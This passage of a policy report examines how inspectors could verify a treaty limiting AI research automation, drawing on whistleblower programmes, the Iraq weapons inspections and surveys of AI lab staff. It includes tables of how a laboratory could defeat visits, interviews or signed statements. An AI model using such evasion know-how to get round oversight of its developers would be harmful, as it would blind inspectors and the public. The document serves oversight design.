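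At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, at least a third also had a grudge, and money played a part in 27% of cases. Whistleblowers have an interest in sounding noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to try to correct for this. Another study, of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who all stood to gain financially from their lawsuits, also found that their top motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

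At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and at least 77% were still employed at the time. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Reporting internally first makes secrecy harder, because when an inspector arrives, the laboratory will first suspect an engineer who has already complained to a manager. Regular visits by inspectors might help by letting staff talk to an outsider before they go to a manager.

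Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of the cases, most often through harassment, and 20–30% of the whistleblowers were unfairly fired. Four received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57%, though it helped 17–30%. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. At least 47% also had to overcome social pressure, and at least 40% had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on the report.

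The sample leaves out failed reports and colleagues who stayed silent, and anonymous whistleblowers are probably rarer in famous cases than in whistleblowing generally. Even with perfect sampling, a figure such as 57% from 30 cases would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Nearly three quarters of the cases are American, and few of these whistleblowers faced surveillance like that of a state watching a strategic laboratory.

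Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office:

- It should pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalties, and the penalties should be high enough that breaking the law does not pay.
- Employers should face a ban on retaliation, and people who receive threats of violence should get witness protection.
- People should be able to report anonymously, through a lawyer or online, and the office should protect their identities from hackers.
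- The office needs enough staff and money to process tips. It should also publicise itself, win public endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

Most of this would work for a treaty, except the online reporting, which fails for anyone whose devices the laboratory controls. Routine visits would provide much of the publicity, since every relevant employee would learn about the channel in person. The advice may matter more under a limit on automation than in most fields, because an engineer could easily be unsure whether agents are doing too much of the work.

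### Paying for reports

Many proposals for AI whistleblowers copy the SEC's rewards of 10–30% of the money collected. The SEC's total payouts have varied widely from year to year.

| Financial year (to September) | Individual awards | Total paid | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

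The 2024 total comes from the law firm Outten & Golden (2026), the 2025 figures from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and the rest from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). Outcomes for individual whistleblowers vary widely. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to one person, nearly a third of that year's total. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) notes that the agency named neither the person nor the company, so a whistleblower can receive a very large reward without being publicly identified. Yet in the first quarter of the same financial year the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

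The SEC's award record would discourage a person deciding whether to report. In 2025 the agency gave awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about one claimant in seven succeeded. Far more people send tips but never make a claim. The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, though two people sent about 12,000 of them. One whistleblower who saved investigators a great deal of time qualified for an award in 2025 but received no payment, because the SEC had not collected any money by the time of its decision. Penalties have also shrunk, and the SEC obtained only about $1.1 billion in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

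Beri and Baker think rewards make people more likely to report, citing Wallmeier's review of experiments, although that review found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens moral motives. Their own cases provide little evidence either way, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them. They are not very worried about false tips, since what matters is how many succeed. Baker and colleagues would reduce the temptation to submit false tips by paying only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently.

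A treaty could not rely on paying whistleblowers 30% of a fine, as the SEC can, because a state that breaks the treaty may never pay one. Member states would have to put money into a fund beforehand and set fixed rewards. The amounts would also need to suit different people. Sam Altman claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and an award of $2.4 million is small by comparison. But it might be more than a data-centre technician or an accountant saves in a career, and these are the people most likely to know about a hidden site.

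Paying a whistleblower could expose them if the state watches bank accounts. The verifier could hold the money abroad until the whistleblower had left the country, but then the reward would appeal mainly to people who already want to emigrate.

The SEC also reduces awards for people who wait too long to report, and did so eight times in 2025. That makes sense for fraud, but an AI inspectorate wants to hear from researchers who have kept quiet for a year. A bonus for early reports would encourage speed without deterring them.

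### A laboratory of 1,000

Suppose a declared laboratory has 1,000 technical staff and each visits the inspectors twice a year. That makes 2,000 visits, or eight on an average working day. If a visit lasts half an hour and two inspectors each spend 45 minutes on it, including preparation and notes, the visits take 3,000 inspector hours a year, which two full-time inspectors could cover. Each employee loses about two hours a year, including the walk there and back.

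Guarding the building takes much more labor. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock requires 17,520 hours a year, the work of about 11 people.

The laboratory might offer to send only 100 people, saying the rest are too busy. The table compares the two arrangements. It assumes that the verifier picks the 100 at random and keeps the same group all year, and that each visitor who knows of a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it within the year. The 5% is a guess, like the 0.5% used earlier for people without a protected channel.

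| | All 1,000 visit | Only 100 visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits a year | 2,000 | 200 |
| Inspector hours | 3,000 | 300 |
| Guard hours | 17,520 | 17,520 |
| Chance of a report if 30 people know | 79% | 14% |
| Chance of a report if five people know | 23% | 2.5% |
| Chance that none of the five is ever sent | 0% | 59% |

Sending 100 people saves only 13% of the total hours and removes most of the chance of a report. If the laboratory picked the 100, it could choose people who had nothing to report.

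Inspectors who can meet only 100 people should choose them by job. If they could narrow the search to 200 people who direct AI agents or allocate computing power, and all five who knew were among them, a random 100 from that group would include at least one of the five 97% of the time.

The smaller group also makes it harder to hide a whistleblower. If inspectors act on a report the next morning, the laboratory will suspect whoever visited the day before. With 1,000 staff in the scheme, that is about eight people, and waiting a month raises the number of visits to about 167. With 100 staff, there are only 17 visits in a month. The verifier could also inspect at random times, so that an inspection would not always mean someone had talked.

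Inspecting large laboratories would put little strain on an inspectorate. The leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff by the 2025 estimate, and inspecting them would take nine or ten inspectors, plus guards for each building.

### How the channel could fail

The laboratory could sabotage this arrangement in several ways, and most of them would leave signs.

| Failure | What inspectors would see | Possible innocent reason |
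| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees do not come | Cancelled visits, mostly from one team | A deadline or an outbreak of flu |
| Employees come but nobody reports anything | Not even a correction of a small mistake | Unusually careful declarations |
| Everyone recites the same answer | Identical phrases, and confident answers about other people's jobs | Staff training on the treaty |
| The staff list is wrong | Visitors mention colleagues who are not on it, or cannot explain their own jobs | Recent hires and contractors |
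| The laboratory punishes people who report | They leave or lose projects more often than other visitors | Ordinary turnover |
| Someone floods the channel | Many similar accusations that prove false | A rumour |

A lack of reported violations is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the laboratory is honest or that its staff are too frightened to report. But honest employees should still find small errors to report, such as an outdated chip count or a project listed under the wrong team. If one visit in 100 normally produced a correction, 2,000 visits in a year would yield about 20, and a year with none would be almost impossible by chance. With only 200 visits, an honest laboratory would have a year with no corrections about 13% of the time.

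The test needs a baseline, which inspectors could get by comparing laboratories in several countries. A careful cheater could defeat the test by telling a few employees to report trivial mistakes. But those employees would know that management was staging the corrections, and they could report this.

Verifiers can spot recited answers more easily if they change the wording of their questions between visits. Scher suggests having five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way, but concedes that this would not stop a highly competent adversary. Employees could refuse more easily if they were asked to sign the statement in the verifier's building, out of management's sight. A refusal would be worth following up even if the employee did not name a violation.

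The main remaining gap is that a small, loyal group could keep forbidden work secret. If five carefully chosen people run the work and everyone else sees only a plausible cover story, the rest of a 1,000-person staff can answer truthfully and the laboratory's declarations will match what they know. The laboratory would still have to keep the cover story consistent with every team's own work, which gets harder as the declarations get more specific.

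## Arranging interviews that people can answer freely

Five loyal people who do forbidden research will not use a reporting channel, however safe it is. Inspectors can still question them, and an interviewee, unlike a whistleblower, can reveal something without intending to. A false account has to match colleagues' answers, the documents and the equipment, and inspectors can investigate any contradiction.

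PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from an American national laboratory, includes former International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) officials' accounts of interviews in Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq at first sent spokesmen who had rehearsed their answers but did not understand the work, and their mistakes created contradictions that wasted both sides' time. The inspectors also had an Iraqi design for a centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, that some of the world's best specialists could not understand. Iraq took two years to produce the man who could explain the design, and his explanation took five minutes.

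Contradictions can also have innocent causes. The inspectors did not believe that two Iraqi teams with related tasks had never worked together until they put both teams at one table, saw how much they hated each other, and decided that the story was probably true. Interviews also corrected the written record, because some of the people behind Iraqi reports of good progress turned out not to understand their own work very well. An AI laboratory's internal reports might similarly exaggerate what its agents do, and talking to the staff could clear the laboratory of a suspected violation.

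### What inspectors may ask under existing rules

Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers, but the Convention gives inspectors only a narrow right to question staff. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets them interview anyone who works at a facility, but only "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party". The state may object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists on it, the question goes to the state in writing, and the state replies instead of the employee. The inspectors may note in their report that the state refused an interview or blocked a question. The state also arranges the interpreters, who could pass on everything they hear.

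When someone alleges that a state has used chemical weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff. The inspectors can often check what these people say by taking samples. No sample would show who chose an experiment, so inspectors at an AI laboratory would depend much more on whether witnesses could speak freely.

The IAEA's powers depend on what each state has accepted. Its standard agreement covers the nuclear material that a state declares, and lawyers disagree about whether it also lets inspectors search for material that the state has hidden. Laura Rockwood, who was an IAEA lawyer for many years, argues that it does. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) rejects this reading and notes that many states do too. The Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement from 1997, is optional. Neither agreement gives inspectors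 a general right to see a scientist alone. Negotiators of a treaty on AI research automation could avoid a similar dispute by stating that inspectors may ask staff about undeclared projects as well as declared ones.

Inspectors had much stronger rights in Iraq after November 2002, when the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 and gave the country a last chance to prove that it had disarmed. Squassoni (2003) sets out the terms in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress. Iraq had to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programmes and could not restrict whom the inspectors interviewed, when or where. The inspectors could exclude Iraqi officials from the room and take witnesses and their families out of the country. No other inspectors had held such broad rights to interview people, and Iraq accepted these terms under threat of war.

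### The Iraqi interviews of 2002 and 2003

In Iraq, the IAEA handled nuclear questions, and a new UN commission, UNMOVIC, handled chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, had led the IAEA until 1997. Earlier inspectors often had to question scientists with an Iraqi minder in the room. According to the British Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, Blix said most of the earlier interviews had gone rather well, but Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated the witnesses in quite a number of them.

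After inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, the right to private interviews was of little use at first, because the scientists did not want them. UN News' *Iraqi personnel decline UN request for private interviews* reports that two people refused to meet UNMOVIC without a witness, so those interviews did not happen. The IAEA flew to a former nuclear site to see a third person alone. That person also refused, and the inspectors held the interview with an Iraqi official present.

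On 20 January 2003, Iraq promised to encourage its scientists to accept private interviews. Eight days later, an IAEA (2003) bulletin reported that UNMOVIC had asked to see 16 people in private and had held no private interviews. One man had come to the hotel with an official and insisted that the official stay as a witness. The next day, the IAEA (2003) corrected the figure to 16 requests involving 13 people. UNMOVIC had asked three of them both before and after Iraq's promise, and they had refused both times.

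UNMOVIC held its first three private interviews just before Blix visited Baghdad on 8 and 9 February, with witnesses who had all previously refused. Blix's statements to the Security Council, collected in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003), describe these interviews as informative. Nobody else accepted UNMOVIC's terms for at least several days afterwards. By 7 March, ten of the 38 people UNMOVIC had approached had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* reports that a senior scientist talked to UNMOVIC for about four hours, and two other witnesses for about two and a half hours each.

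UNMOVIC held 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). The IAEA did better, interviewing 17 people of its own choosing at places it chose, according to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). At first, the witnesses insisted on having an Iraqi observer present. Later ones agreed to come alone but asked for a tape recording, and in the end two people spoke in private without a recording. The agency found most of the interviews a significant help.

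A scientist interviewed in private probably wants a tape because, without one or an official witness, they cannot prove to a suspicious government that they gave nothing away. Under Resolution 1441, each scientist had to decide whether to do without that proof, and anyone who agreed might have looked disloyal.

The government also seems to have influenced those decisions. Blix reported in March that Iraq appeared to have encouraged people not to ask for minders or tapes, and acceptances then rose quickly. If a government can get scientists to agree to private interviews by encouraging them, a scientist who agrees to one is not necessarily free to speak.

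### The argument about taking scientists abroad

Some observers thought that only interviews outside Iraq would work, because the government could punish witnesses at home. Others thought that witnesses would also need permanent asylum. Squassoni reports that Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the earlier UN inspectorate, suggested that the inspectorate could have accounted for the weapons programmes quickly if it had had "100 green cards" to hand out during inspections. A bill in the US Senate would have given visas to scientists from the Iraqi programmes.

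Blix replied that it was not the UN's job to entice defectors or abduct people. He also doubted that inspectors could take people abroad if the Iraqi government refused to let them go. By the end of December Iraq had agreed to let scientists leave if they personally chose to. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said he would use the power to take witnesses abroad if they could be sure of either asylum or a safe return, according to an IAEA (2002) bulletin. The agency also wanted the families' consent, since a trip abroad might draw attention to a scientist.

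A former inspector who had conducted dozens of interviews in Iraq raised a stronger objection in PNNL's recordings. He expected scientists to leave their families behind, so the government could still threaten them. Resolution 1441 let inspectors take families too, which would have reduced the problem, but they probably could not have moved every parent, brother and sister whom the government might threaten.

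Nobody tested either view. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that he would soon request interviews abroad, but the inspectors left on 18 March and the invasion began the next day. By then the IAEA had settled the practical rules, including where to hold the interviews and how to guarantee asylum. It had interviewed only three Iraqis abroad, all of whom were already living in exile.

### Had the scientists told the truth?

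If the Iraqi scientists denied that Iraq still had the weapons, their denials were broadly true. *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) reported in June that UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programmes. The IAEA had found no evidence that the nuclear programme had restarted, though it had not had time to finish its review. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not made a concerted effort to restart its nuclear programme. These findings do not show that every scientist answered every question honestly, and Iraq had certainly lied about its biological weapons in the 1990s.

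In Iraq, scientists apparently insisted on having minders at their interviews even when there was little left to hide, because they feared the government whatever the truth was. Their insistence had been easy to mistake for a sign of concealment. If honest and dishonest witnesses are equally likely to refuse a private interview, a refusal is not evidence of a violation. Inspectors at an AI laboratory should therefore be careful about what they infer from a nervous engineer who wants a company lawyer in the room.

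The Iraqi case also suggests that inspectors need time. Iraq gave UNMOVIC 31 lists of scientists, five of which named people who had handled or destroyed prohibited materials. Anthrax was one of the biggest open questions, but inspectors left before they could interview the listed people who had helped to destroy it. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, Blix called these witnesses the most interesting lead UNMOVIC would have followed. He said the Iraqis might have destroyed all their documents, but "they couldn't destroy all the people". Inspectors at an automated laboratory would have far fewer people to interview.

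### Choosing the conditions

Excluding company minders from interviews is most useful if employees cannot choose to have one, because attending without one then reveals nothing about a person's loyalty. Employees could still decline to answer particular questions. Those who want a lawyer could bring an independent one, paid for by a treaty fund, since a company lawyer has a duty to the company. The verifier should also bring its own interpreters. In return, the laboratory could see the list of permitted topics in advance and object to any that would expose trade secrets.

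**Recording.** A recording preserves the exact words, so other specialists can check the interviewer's understanding and compare witnesses' phrasing. But anyone who fears the laboratory will hear the tape will stick to the official account. Sealing the tape does not solve this, because a government could order the witness to ask for it. Blix thought interviews with no third party and no tape would be the most credible. Two inspectors taking notes would preserve much of the detail.

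If interviews take place at the workplace, inspectors can arrive without warning and ask an engineer to open the logs under discussion. However, colleagues will notice who talks for an hour, and the room may contain microphones. A building that the verifier controls offers privacy, but the engineer has to describe the logs from memory. An inspector can combine the two by asking for a demonstration at the engineer's desk and discussing it later in private. Interviewing a witness abroad puts them beyond the reach of local police for a while, but this would help little if the main danger is losing a job or facing a lawsuit, since either could happen after the trip.

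If the inspected party chooses the witnesses, it can send well-rehearsed spokesmen, as Iraq did. The verifier should choose them, and should have its own list of staff to compare with the official one. When Iraq gave UNMOVIC about 400 names, UNMOVIC already had more. The IAEA received a list of 430 key technical staff and thought it covered most of the people who mattered. From the list and its interviews, the agency found that less than a third of the old centrifuge staff still worked for the company that had succeeded their group. Because the programme's expertise had largely dispersed, this was evidence that it had not revived. When an AI laboratory claims to have stopped a project, a verifier could similarly use a staff list and interviews to check whether the project's researchers have dispersed.

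Offering to move a witness's family removes part of the threat of retaliation, and it matters most where the state can punish relatives. But if asylum depends on having something to reveal, witnesses have a reason to invent it, as some Iraqi defectors did before the 2003 war. The verifier could avoid this by granting asylum based on the danger a witness faces, regardless of what they say. It would also have to make the offer to everyone it interviews, because an offer to only one person would suggest to the state that this person had talked.

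Leaders could easily give their staff a public instruction to cooperate. ElBaradei asked Iraq's leaders to tell scientists that private interviews were in the national interest. Scher cites a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The head of an AI laboratory could similarly order staff to answer inspectors fully, and employees who did so could then say that they had only followed instructions. Iraq's promise of 20 January shows that such an instruction may have little immediate effect if staff doubt that their leaders mean it.

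### Interviews at a laboratory

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular interviews to counter employers who stop their staff from contacting the verifier. These would be semi-structured, with the inspector preparing topics and then following up on what the person says. The paper also proposes that inspectors interview key staff and review code and documents when they visit AI developers. A developer could evade these inspections by moving the work to an organisation it has not registered, so inspectors should ask where former colleagues have gone.

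At the laboratory of 1,000 technical staff discussed earlier, inspectors might hold 50 interviews a year. If each interview takes two inspectors three hours, about as long as the interviews in Baghdad, and preparation and notes take them another three hours each, the total is 600 inspector-hours, less than half of one inspector's working year.

Suppose that five people know of a violation. If the inspectors choose the 50 at random from the whole staff, they have a 23% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If they can narrow the choice to the 200 people who direct AI agents or allocate computing power, and all five are in that group, the chance rises to 77%. The five could lie, but each would have to do so for three hours, to specialists who had questioned dozens of their colleagues, without knowing which answers the inspectors could check.

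The ten-minute visits described earlier reach everyone, and these longer interviews let inspectors pursue a contradiction, so the two would work best together. If inspectors held long interviews only after receiving a tip, the laboratory would quickly learn to treat every invitation as a sign of one. Some of the 50 should therefore be chosen at random, even though random choices are less likely to find the five.

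Inspectors should treat witnesses politely even when they doubt them. In PNNL's recordings, the experienced inspector says he made it a rule never to tell anyone they were lying. He saw the witness as "on duty" rather than lying, and tried to work out which answers were the witness's own and which came from superiors. An AI researcher whose employer has supplied a script is in a similar position. Asking the researcher for an example, or asking how they learned something, would probably be more useful than accusing them of lying.

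### Inspectors who stay

A resident inspector can see how work changes from week to week, which a single interview cannot show. Scher takes as a model the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors observe the daily operation of nuclear plants. At an AI laboratory, a resident could attend the meeting at which a team chooses its next experiments, and notice if the person who signs the plan has stopped reading it. Staff would also often talk to the inspector informally, which would attract less attention than going to a scheduled interview.

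A laboratory could try to control informal conversation by escorting the resident inspector everywhere. At one stage, Iraq sent up to five minders for every UNMOVIC inspector, and after talks in January it agreed to reduce the ratio to about one. Even one escort would defeat the purpose of informal conversation, so a treaty would have to limit escorts to rooms that contain real secrets. Residents might also become too friendly with the people they watch, which is a reason to rotate them regularly.

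The laboratory's government would worry more that a resident inspector was a spy. During the 1990s, Iraq complained that UN inspectors were gathering intelligence for their own governments, and some of the claims proved true, according to Squassoni. Many of those inspectors were on loan from national governments. UNMOVIC required its inspectors to be UN employees instead, but critics feared that the best experts would not give up good careers for temporary UN jobs. This problem would be worse for an AI inspectorate, which would have to compete with laboratories' salaries.

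The chemical weapons rules offer a partial compromise. A state can reject an inspector at any time, but the rejection takes effect only after 30 days, and a state that has received notice of an inspection cannot remove anyone from the team. A similar rule for resident inspectors would let a government object to a particular person but not expel them immediately after an awkward question.

Some 2026 proposals in the United States would place evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators normally test models' abilities and safeguards, so they might notice that a model has become able to do research but not learn whether the company is using it for its own research. To find out, they would need the right to question staff. They would also answer to an American authority, so the Chinese government would have little reason to trust their reports unless Chinese or international staff could take part.

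The legal basis for evaluators' presence also matters. METR worked with OpenAI by agreement, and OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a dispute over what they had shared with an outside organisation. If evaluators enter under a law or treaty, the rules can state which conversations are part of an employee's job, so employees do not have to guess.

### Signed statements and lie detectors

Scher would collect signed statements from five or more employees, which costs far less than residents. The statements are modeled on the American law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify company accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Signing makes one named person responsible for the claim and gives an honest manager a reason to ask questions first.

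The main weakness of signed statements is that people who don't know of a violation can sign in good faith. If five people out of 1,000 know of one and five signatories are chosen at random from the staff, there is only about a 2.5% chance that any of them knows. Choosing from the 200 people in the most relevant jobs raises the chance to about 12%, if that group includes all five who know. The verifier would do better to require signatures from whoever controls computing power and whoever approves experiments, and to make each of them describe the decisions that people still take. Inspectors could then interview the signatories about those descriptions.

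| Arrangement | What it can show | How a laboratory could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visiting interviewers | Contradictions between people's accounts | Coach the staff or leave names off the list |
| Resident inspectors | How the division of work changes over time | Move forbidden work to another site |
| Embedded evaluators | What the models can do | Show them an older model or limit their contact with staff |
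| Signed statements | Who is responsible for a claim | Choose signatories who know nothing |

Lie detectors would add little to any of these. A polygraph records physical reactions such as pulse, breathing and sweating, which fear can cause as easily as lying. Scher cites a 2003 review by the US National Research Council that casts doubt on polygraph screening, but the CIA and the National Security Agency require it for all their personnel.

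Screening is hard because nearly everyone tested is innocent. A fairly good test might catch 80% of liars and wrongly flag 15% of honest people. In the laboratory of 1,000, it would flag four of the five people who know of the violation, along with about 149 who do not. Scher suggests that even an unreliable result could prompt further investigation. Here that would mean investigating about 153 people to find four, and some of the 149 might be too frightened afterwards to tell an inspector anything.

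## Asking researchers how much of the work AI does

Even researchers who are honest and free to speak can mislead an inspector. They know what they did last week, but not how long it would have taken without AI, and most see little of what other teams do. If asked how much faster AI makes them, they can only guess. AI companies have relied on the same kind of guess to judge whether a model can replace a researcher, so there is some evidence on how far to trust it.

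### How well people judge their own speed

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers who maintain open-source software listed tasks they already intended to do, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. The developers predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but the developers were wrong to think that AI had sped them up.

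The slowdown did not reappear in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI stayed out of the trial. Some refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

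An inspector could hardly repeat this experiment at a laboratory, since no company would delay half its research for a foreign official. The inspector would have to rely on people's estimates, which depend heavily on the question. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. The two can differ because someone might use AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a week, but gain little value if the chart hardly matters.

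Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could check two of them against public results and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random. METR recommends asking managers, who have to decide whether spending on AI is worthwhile, rather than the people using it. An inspector could ask a manager what the team delivered this quarter and what it delivered a year ago.

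### What AI companies have asked their staff

Most of the published company surveys are Anthropic's. Some appear in system cards, documents developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

| Date | Who answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 50% more productive, with Claude used in 60% of their work |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | Median output doubled; the mean more than tripled |
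| March 2026 | 130 research staff, in a poll on the chat service Slack | Median output about four times as high with Claude Mythos Preview |
| April 2026 | 18 staff | One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer |

For the first survey, Anthropic (2025) also interviewed 53 people at length. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 27% of the work staff did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Some of it may have been valuable, but people who count all of it as time saved will overstate their gain.

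The fourfold figure attracted the most criticism. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that it was unclear what staff had been estimating. Producing four times as much code is very different from advancing research four times as fast. Redwood wanted a third party to survey and interview employees, managers and leaders, and would give most weight to people who understood the difference. Anthropic also thinks the true gain was somewhat below fourfold, according to Tokenfeed.

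Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes an 18-person survey that came closer to what a verifier wants to know, but the sample was very small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 18 at random, one "yes" would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 27% of staff. It may also be wrong to treat the answers as votes, because the one person who said yes might have misjudged the model, or might have worked on the one team where it really could do a junior colleague's job. An inspector should interview that person to find out which.

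In May, METR (2026) reviewed the case Anthropic made in a February report on the risks of its models. METR concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers. Staff could all truthfully answer that the model cannot replace a junior researcher even as the laboratory's pace of progress doubles.

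### Fifteen interviews at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, the closest thing so far to an inspection of AI research automation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, took no payment, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. The team also saw staff surveys, headcounts, and data on computing and on unreleased models.

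METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of this too. METR was this uncertain even with cooperative staff and far more data than any interview could provide. If a treaty had forbidden laboratories to let AI double the pace of their research, METR could not have said whether Anthropic was complying.

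METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. An inspectorate could avoid part of this problem by keeping evidence confidential, as METR did, and publishing only its conclusions. But a rival government would then have to trust the inspectors, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

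People who have seen much of the same evidence still disagree about it. In August, Anthropic revised its threshold for the speed-up of research in its *Risk Report* (2026) and told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and accepted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

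The argument continued in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not trigger the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An engineer who sees only one team's work cannot settle a question on which people with data from the whole company disagree.

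### Decisions, hours and permissions

However, an engineer can say who made a particular decision. Chan and colleagues propose four measures (numbers 6, 7, 8 and 14 on their list) that depend on what staff do, think or delegate. An inspector could check what three of them cover.

The first is a regular survey that asks staff questions such as how many hours a week AI saves on a given task. It is cheap and can show whether AI helps some teams more than others. Besides being subject to the errors described above, it could show a falling benefit when AI takes over a task completely, because researchers may stop thinking of the task as part of their job and so stop reporting any gain from it.

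Chan and colleagues would also ask how AI contributed to each high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run or dividing chips between teams. The people responsible would record whether AI had produced the options, done the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. A company could add these questions to the form managers already use to approve such decisions, so that they answer while they still remember. Managers might understate AI's part to protect their reputations. The company would also have to define which decisions count, and under a treaty it would have a reason to leave out those it had already handed over to AI.

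The third measure is how researchers spend their time, recorded by software that classifies what is on their screens. A shift from designing experiments and writing code to instructing AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 coding sessions, where people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. But the software misses work done away from a screen, such as thinking about a problem on the way home, and a change in company priorities unrelated to AI could also change how researchers spend their time. Staff may also resent the software, especially if a foreign inspector can read the results.

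Finally, a laboratory could list what its AI systems are allowed to do without a person's approval, such as changing the code of a live product or starting a training run. Laboratories already have to decide this, so the list would be fairly easy to compile. But practice may differ from the rules. A manager may grant exceptions freely or approve every request without reading it. An inspector who has read the list can ask an engineer about the most recent exception.

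Companies would collect most of this information themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that the companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations check the results or run the surveys. At a briefing in Washington in September, Chan said of the laboratories' accounts of their models' safety that "we can't trust them completely" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

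### A model interview

The interview below asks about recent events that left a record. Before it starts, the inspector should have the log of the team's experiments, the approval for the latest large training run and the dates on which the AI agents were unavailable. At low automation, AI helps people with their tasks. At high automation, AI does most of the work but people still make the important decisions, and at full automation people do nothing essential.

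| Question | Low automation | High automation | Full automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Who proposed your team's last experiment? | The researcher or a colleague | An agent offered 20 ideas and the researcher chose one | An agent; the researcher may not have heard of it |
| 2. What did you expect it to show? | A prediction, with reasons | The main idea, with help from the agent's notes | Whatever is in the agent's summary |
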